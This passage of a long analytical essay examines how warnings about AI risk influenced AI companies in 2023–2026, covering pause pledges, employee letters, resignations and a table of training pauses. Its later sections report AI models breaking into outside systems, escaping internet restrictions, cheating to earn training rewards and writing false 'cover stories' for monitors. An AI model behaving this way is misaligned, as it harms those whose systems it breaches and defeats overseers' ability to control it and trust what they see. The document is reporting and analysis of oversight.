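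Hassabis did not say so during the strike. But in January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause, and he said he thought so. That is close to what the London strikers had asked for, though his condition was stricter because it included countries as well as companies. The strike may have had some influence, but Hassabis had already argued for international cooperation on AI, and he was answering a hypothetical question. Even so, the request was realistic. An executive can make a conditional offer without falling behind competitors, and the offer gives them information that the 2023 statement did not.

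The signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such a ban would cost companies little revenue today, because superintelligence does not exist, but several companies have said they aim to build it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or at what point a system on the way to superintelligence would become illegal.

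Its demand has since reached the US Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that a Democratic congresswoman has called for a ban on superintelligence and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing it. Company leaders moved partly in the same direction in September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC7 reports, but neither asked for a ban. They were also responding to recent incidents and to public warnings from former Anthropic researchers, so the statement from the previous autumn is unlikely to be the main cause.

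### A promise to stop and its withdrawal

The most demanding promise came from a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

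Outside warnings probably contributed to this. The two letters were in the news in the spring of 2023, and the British government started the series of summits that November. But the idea of a framework with thresholds also came from safety researchers, and Anthropic had adopted one before any government asked. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up.

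These promises were weak from the start because each company chose its own thresholds and could later change them, and no one could punish a company that broke its word. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now consider a delay if the risk was serious and the company had a significant lead, but it would not be bound to hold back if a competitor was close. In exchange, it promised more disclosure, with regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

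One reason Anthropic gave was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Another was that other companies and governments had not adopted similar rules to the extent it had hoped. It also said the science was less clear than it had assumed in 2023. Tests often could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous but couldn't establish that it was, so a rule that depended on a clear threshold was hard to apply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

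Critics replied that a pledge to put safety before speed is tested only when a rival is close. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it had since benefited from its pledge because recruits, customers and legislators took it as a sign that the company was different. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the change understandable but told *Time* it was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

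Anthropic's argument has some merit. As in the two-company example, a joint pause can be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than a pause alone, so a company that has promised to pause alone will often be tempted to break its promise. But this supports replacing the pledge with a conditional one, in which Anthropic would pause if its rivals did and would help build ways to check that they had all paused. Anthropic instead made its restraint depend on being ahead. Under that rule, two careful, equally advanced companies could both continue, even if each would have accepted a joint pause.

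Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, though no rule required it to. This counts against the view that the company would never slow down alone after dropping its pledge. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's share prospectus a month earlier had presented pacing as something the whole industry would have to do, apart from the access Anthropic would give outside evaluators. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the company's published commitments, and they have no better way to predict the next one.

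### Companies founded out of fear

Some people who accepted the warnings responded by starting AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, had spent two decades warning that AGI would kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but the founders' private messages support part of the claim.

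On 25 May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, Altman made the "someone else will build it" argument in an email to Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

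In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to their OpenAI co-founder Musk about his wish to control the company. They reminded him that OpenAI had been created to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Hassabis might establish, and objected to a structure that would allow Musk to become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and then launched xAI.

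In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit the danger of a race by promising to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first. This is an unusual promise for a company, and it would meet Saunders's demand that a company say when it would stop. However, it leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival shares its values.

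Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021 because they were concerned about safe development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

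Anthropic's founders make three main points in their defence. Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. A successful company can set an example, as Anthropic did with its safety framework, which other companies followed with their own. And legislators listen more closely to a leading developer than to an outside critic.

Anthropic's early conduct fits this account. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It probably gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT. But it began releasing Claude in 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Each step was defensible by itself, and together they added another competitor to the race.

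By 2025 Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it has overtaken OpenAI. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The founders could answer that other companies would pursue the same goal without them. That may be true, but it is much harder to establish in 2026 than it looked in 2015, because OpenAI and Anthropic created much of the competition that each now cites.

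Nobody can know how the past decade would have gone without the warnings. Google would presumably have continued developing AI, since it had the researchers and the computers. It might have moved more slowly, since it had been reluctant to release the chatbots it built before ChatGPT. The founders' documents show that fear of AI in the wrong hands was one of their motives, but not that it was the only one or that AI would have arrived later without the warnings.

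A warning that AI will be powerful enough to end humanity also implies that whoever controls it will be extremely powerful. Capable, ambitious listeners who think they are more trustworthy than the leading developer can conclude that they should build it first. Telling them only that AI is dangerous doesn't rebut that conclusion. A warner who disagrees with it needs to explain why another careful company would make things worse and suggest something else for the listener to do.

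### Do executives warn out of self-interest?

Once people who had founded companies out of fear of AI were trying to sell shares, critics began to question their motives for voicing that fear. Some say executives talk about extinction because it makes their product sound powerful. Others say they do it to shape the rules, either so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply or so that companies mostly supervise themselves.

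In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators questioned the timing of the companies' warnings in autumn 2026, just before US elections and planned share sales. They said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that kill people. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik has argued that the regulation the large AI companies propose amounts to self-regulation, and his newspaper repeats the point in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

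Tom's Hardware finds it ironic that Anthropic warns of extinction while proposing a safety bill that applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. But the threshold may not show that the bill is weak. The bill would be nearly useless against extinction if it made companies act only after such losses. If it made them look for risks of that size in advance, as California's 2025 law on advanced AI does with similar figures, the threshold would simply define what counts as a catastrophe.

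There is also evidence that the fear is genuine. Altman and Amodei were worried about AI years before either had a product to sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told ABC News that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to its pause in training. The warnings have drawn political attacks. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead amid the safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company using fear to sell shares would be unlikely to cite safety risks as a reason to hold off, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

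Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because the company was legally required to give investors the same account it gave the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

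Journalists emphasized the length of these warnings. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's filing gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the public version the section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing firm that is not expected to cause a global catastrophe, ran to 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts and lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

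US law requires companies to disclose such risks to investors, and the disclosures help protect a company if investors later sue, as CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* explains. A company can list an outcome without expecting it. Lawyers would recommend such an admission anyway, so it is poor evidence that a company is sincerely alarmed or that it is using the warning as a sales technique.

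thezvi, who thinks the danger is real and large, complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down what the company would sacrifice for safety. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction attracted investors, it would presumably have emphasized it more in a document written for them. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had every reason to question whether a company whose models misbehave can keep growing. This counts against the charge that the warnings are marketing, at least to investors. Customers and governments might still be impressed by claims that a model is dangerously capable.

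Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). That rise is weak evidence of whether buyers dismissed the warning or believed it. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Selling the shares would not protect an investor from extinction, so even an investor who believes the warning has no financial reason to avoid them.

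In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its success depended largely on having the most capable models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reports. It said that staying at the frontier inherently involved a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, and that the returns on its safety work were uncertain. Wang and Soni add that Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety in a sample week in July, and that it released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

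Critics can fairly say that this is a small share for a company whose chief executive, according to Nolan, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But one week may not be typical, and some safety work needs people more than computers. Racing also doesn't prove that a company doubts its own warning, as the two-company example showed. Sincere and self-interested executives would often make the same statements, so the most useful evidence is whether they support rules that would reduce the risk but hurt their own companies. Marketing or a wish to burden smaller rivals would not easily explain why an executive supported giving inspectors the power to stop his own company's next release.

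## Warnings from inside the companies

An employee who gives up her shares to warn of extinction is harder to accuse of trying to sell shares than an executive who gives the same warning. Staff also see unreleased models and know how their company makes decisions. But the company pays them and can dismiss them, and their contracts may limit what they can say in public.

### OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had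 never given it close to the promised fifth.

Outsiders could hardly have caught the shortfall earlier, because OpenAI had said it would spread the computing power over four years but not how much the team would get in any one year. The team could get too little for months without OpenAI clearly breaking its promise.

Another dispute that month ended differently. Vox reported on 17 May that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week the company was releasing former employees from the agreements.

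In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made broader demands in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for no punishment of staff who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed. No leading company accepted the whole list. In 2025, California met part of it with a law that forbids large AI companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

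OpenAI could meet the demand about criticism by sending former employees a letter. This took little effort and did not help its rivals, and the recipients could confirm that it had happened. Nobody at the company wanted to defend the threat in public, either. Letting staff publish confidential information is harder, because the company has to decide which disclosures are justified and its rivals will read them. A culture of open criticism is also hard to verify from outside.

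Publicity may have contributed more to the change than the narrow demand did, since employees had been signing these agreements for years before Vox wrote about them. The change made it easier to warn people about OpenAI, but it didn't get the safety researchers more computing power.

### A request for the option to slow down

Two years later, a far larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argued that the world may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately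 pace the frontier".

Someone could sign this request without believing that development should slow down now. It was addressed to the government, so signing it didn't mean accusing an employer, and no manager had to respond. The signatories blamed competitive pressure, which let executives agree that development was moving too fast without admitting to recklessness. They wrote about losing control of AI but did not mention extinction.

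In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi calls the letter masterfully worded for these reasons. He would have been more explicit about the existential risk, but thinks the letter could not have said much more without losing some signatories.

By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared slightly later counts with LinkedIn employee numbers and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, since it seems to divide signatories from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone. The total later reached 1,386, according to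 Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026).

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei is the only head of a leading company among the 20 names at the top of the list.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The day after the letter came out, thezvi named no other company that had endorsed it and found xAI's absence conspicuous. It is hard to know why other companies stayed silent, or why nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed. The employees may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not yet seen the letter.

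Seventy signatories had added public comments by 28 July. Many wrote about how fast AI was progressing or how competition kept anyone from stopping alone. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, said that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that he didn't know where this would end. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people in the US, China and the companies could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down. In the two-company example, a company's decision to pause likewise depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause.

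Ullas Gargi of Meta pointed to the success of the treaty that protected the ozone layer. The same kind of success raised support for climate policies in the 63-country experiment.

### Did the wording make the difference?

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could explain the turnout regardless of the letter's wording. Nine people told The New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered after that disclosure to discuss what to do. Many of them agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

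Yet only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the break-in. It could still have been the main cause. People naturally commented on the letter's subject, automated research, and OpenAI's staff may not have wanted to bring up their company's worst incident in public. But the idea of a way to slow down predated the break-in. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

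The comments are better evidence that the wording affected who could sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Dawn Song, a research executive at Meta, wrote that pacing might never be necessary. At least six of the 70 expressed similar reservations, and some of them would probably have refused to sign a call for an immediate slowdown. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed the same request, but he thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

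Employers' approval may also have made it easier for staff to sign. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it himself, so staff at those two companies took little risk by adding their names. The companies' endorsements also don't show that the letter persuaded them, because OpenAI had helped write the text it endorsed.

The wording probably explains why people with such different views could sign together, and the break-in and the speed of progress explain why so many were ready to sign that week. The organisers could check part of this by publishing when each person signed. If hundreds of people had signed before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the break-in would be a much weaker explanation.

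Because the letter was broad, a manager reading the names can't tell how many signers would support delaying her own company's next model. The letter also left the companies free to wait for the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, noticed this and, in his comment, asked companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

### From a resignation to a pledge in five days

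Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He did research on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, whereas many of the people who had spoken out before him worked in safety.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but he criticised them for different things. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. CTech reports that he thought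 preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers only had methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

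More senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), but the audience was now larger and the politics had changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. The Hugging Face break-in had also given readers a recent example of the problem he described.

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its organisers want stronger safeguards and want to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Appealing to those commitments is more specific than calling for caution in general, and it resembles Mayer and colleagues' advice that employees link a moral argument to something the company already claims to value. Workers who act as a group are also harder to dismiss than a single employee.

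Six people told The New York Times that some workers urged top executives that week to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Altman told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. The London hunger strikers had wanted this kind of conditional offer from Hassabis, although Altman made his in private and attached no date or way of checking.

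Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
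3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This step fills a gap in the 2023 pause letter, which didn't say who would verify a pause. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He describes them as checking and reporting, but does not give them the power to stop a training run.

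Altman agreed that development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

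Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China. That left the second and third steps without the government support they depend on.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Freezing every company's position would preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a reason to have someone else set the limits, though it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

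Coxon's resignation more plausibly affected when Amodei published his essay, and how many people paid attention, than led to the pledge. Amodei said the break-in and the speeding up of AI research had changed his mind. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests that the discussion began before Coxon left. Amodei's essay was also long and included a three-step plan, so he may have started it before 8 September.

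Staff pressure and the break-in also overlap as explanations, because the break-in alarmed employees, who then pressed their executives. The executives had heard about the break-in directly as well.

### Why staff had kept quiet

"It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues after Coxon's post, according to The New York Times. "It's just public-facing now." The fear had circulated in group chats and at private dinners before people expressed it under their own names in September.

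According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Leahy is an outsider with a cause to promote, but his explanation fits Coxon's. It also fits the July letter, where nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names even though its request was mild and two of the companies approved of it.

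A company can cancel agreements like those that kept OpenAI's former staff quiet in 2024, but the fear of damaging one's reputation by sounding extreme goes away only after enough respected colleagues have spoken. After Coxon and Hubinger spoke out, Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All four had signed the letter in July. Signing a cautious text may have made the blunter statements easier, or the most worried people may simply have done both.

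Coxon told The New York Times that incidents such as the break-in had increased his concern that models were developing faster than companies could control them. But he described leaving as "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", and his account doesn't include a decisive argument. People's explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable, and one resignation proves little. Still, Coxon's three years at the two companies before he left suggest that a single conversation may not be enough to win over an employee.

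### Unreleased models and unfinished promises

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers had not found technical ways to control these models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

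The sources said that as models get more capable, they get better at earning rewards in training by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. They also said that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This makes the cheating harder to catch, since a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning may see only what the model has learned to show.

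Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But in September, Marks had written that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Coxon had heard executives express fear in private. These accounts may describe different executives. They could also all be true of the same executives, who might worry about superintelligence in general but know less than their researchers about how the latest model behaved in testing. If so, those executives would need the test results more than another argument about extinction.

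Readers can't check who the sources were or how many colleagues agreed with them. People who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Infobae reports that under these requirements, published on 18 November, OpenAI demands stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. If this was the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic decided on it before the Axios report came out, so the report can't have caused it. The employees' concerns still might have, because they presumably raised them at work before talking to Axios.

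One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. The Anthropic spokesperson said that this "doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models, supports that. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had also warned in his comment on the July letter that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced capabilities could move into private systems that no independent body examines and only a few people can use. A company could therefore heed a warning about releasing a model and still leave much of the danger in place.

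The report quickly became a political issue. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said it would stop releasing models.

The promises and proposals from September had made uneven progress by early December:

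| Promise or proposal | Who made it | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but the companies were holding back some access, according to thezvi |
| Common standards and limits on pace in democratic countries | Amodei proposed it | A voluntary White House accord favoured steps like embedded evaluators, and Amodei was still asking for a law on pace |
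| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Amodei proposed it | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Slowing down alongside rivals | Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing | OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back a model, but separately |

The companies have therefore kept only part of the evaluator promise. The rest matters because an evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show differs little from the outside testers companies already use. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate concern, but the companies knew they had secrets when they promised evaluators access like an employee's. They could publish a list of what evaluators may not see, so that outsiders could judge whether the exceptions concern trade secrets or safety.

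In his November essay, Amodei said the law should require embedded evaluators, among other things. A legal requirement would meet part of Karpf's objection, since a company could not withdraw the evaluators' access whenever it became inconvenient.

### Leaving or staying

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon left the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work. Mishkin suggested that AI workers might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

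Leaving a company can make a warning more believable. Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Leaving also frees people to speak bluntly and withdraws their labour from work they think is dangerous. But a large company can replace one researcher, and someone who has left no longer sees the new models or attends the meetings where people decide what to do with them.

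Departures alone have rarely changed a company's course. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders left. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Each departure may also leave a company with fewer people who object.

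Employees who stayed have prompted at least one costly action. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, which they could do because they still worked there and had seen the tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July letter and later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But Pachocki has far more authority than most employees, and OpenAI was already under pressure after the break-ins.

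The case against staying is that it can turn into the "someone else will build it" argument. An employee can say for years that she has more influence inside while helping to build the thing she fears. Coxon thought something like this had happened to Anthropic as a whole. Hubinger, who shares much of his fear, stayed and thinks the company is trying its best.

September's events suggest that resigning and staying can complement each other. Coxon's resignation drew attention, and he was hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee because Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic. They also risked punishment by their employer, which he no longer faced. Some employees can change companies instead of staying put or leaving the field. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he signed the July letter, although he also took his skills to another company in the race.

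A credible threat to leave may achieve more than leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers listen more closely to complaints from people who could go elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was chief executive again within days, though investors had also pressed for his return. Nearly all the staff made the threat together, and the board could meet their demand immediately. The signatories of the July letter were a small minority of staff and made no threat.

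An employee who stays can protect herself against endless excuses by deciding in advance what would change her mind, as Saunders asks companies to do. She might tell her manager that she will resign if the company releases a model that has failed a particular test. If twenty of her colleagues say the same, the manager has to take that into account before the company decides whether to release the model.

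## Incidents and failed tests compared with arguments

When an employee promises to resign if her company releases a model that failed a test, she hopes the result will influence the company more than her opinion would. Events in 2026 give some reason to think it might. The table below lists eight occasions between July and November when OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or delayed work. Seven of these decisions followed an incident, a test result or a threshold in a safety framework.

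Timing alone understates the influence of arguments, though, because a steady influence doesn't show up in the dates of events the way the effect of a sudden break-in does.

### Eight pauses in five months

The most serious incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

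Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three cybersecurity tests. A faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

OpenAI had a second escape on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot.

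OpenAI's decision about Astra, a model it was preparing for release, did not follow an accident. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

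Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

| When | What came before | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Strengthen research systems and monitoring | Delay, no figure given |
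| Until 28 August | Break-in and early results from Astra | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks | Gather more evidence of safe behaviour | Delay to future versions of Astra |
| 7 August | Astra possibly at the Critical level | OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Varied by project | Meet the requirements first | Delay to Astra's development and release |
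| July–August | Claude's unauthorised access | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Over by 31 August | Add more layers of defence | No figure given |
| July–August | Claude's unauthorised access | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, some longer | Add monitoring | No figure given |
| September | Agent reached a public chatbot | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Close the gap and test again | Delay, and one model's training abandoned |
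| September | Internal tests | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Its researchers' safety concerns | A planned launch |
| November | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Meet a higher standard of safety | Less than six weeks' progress |

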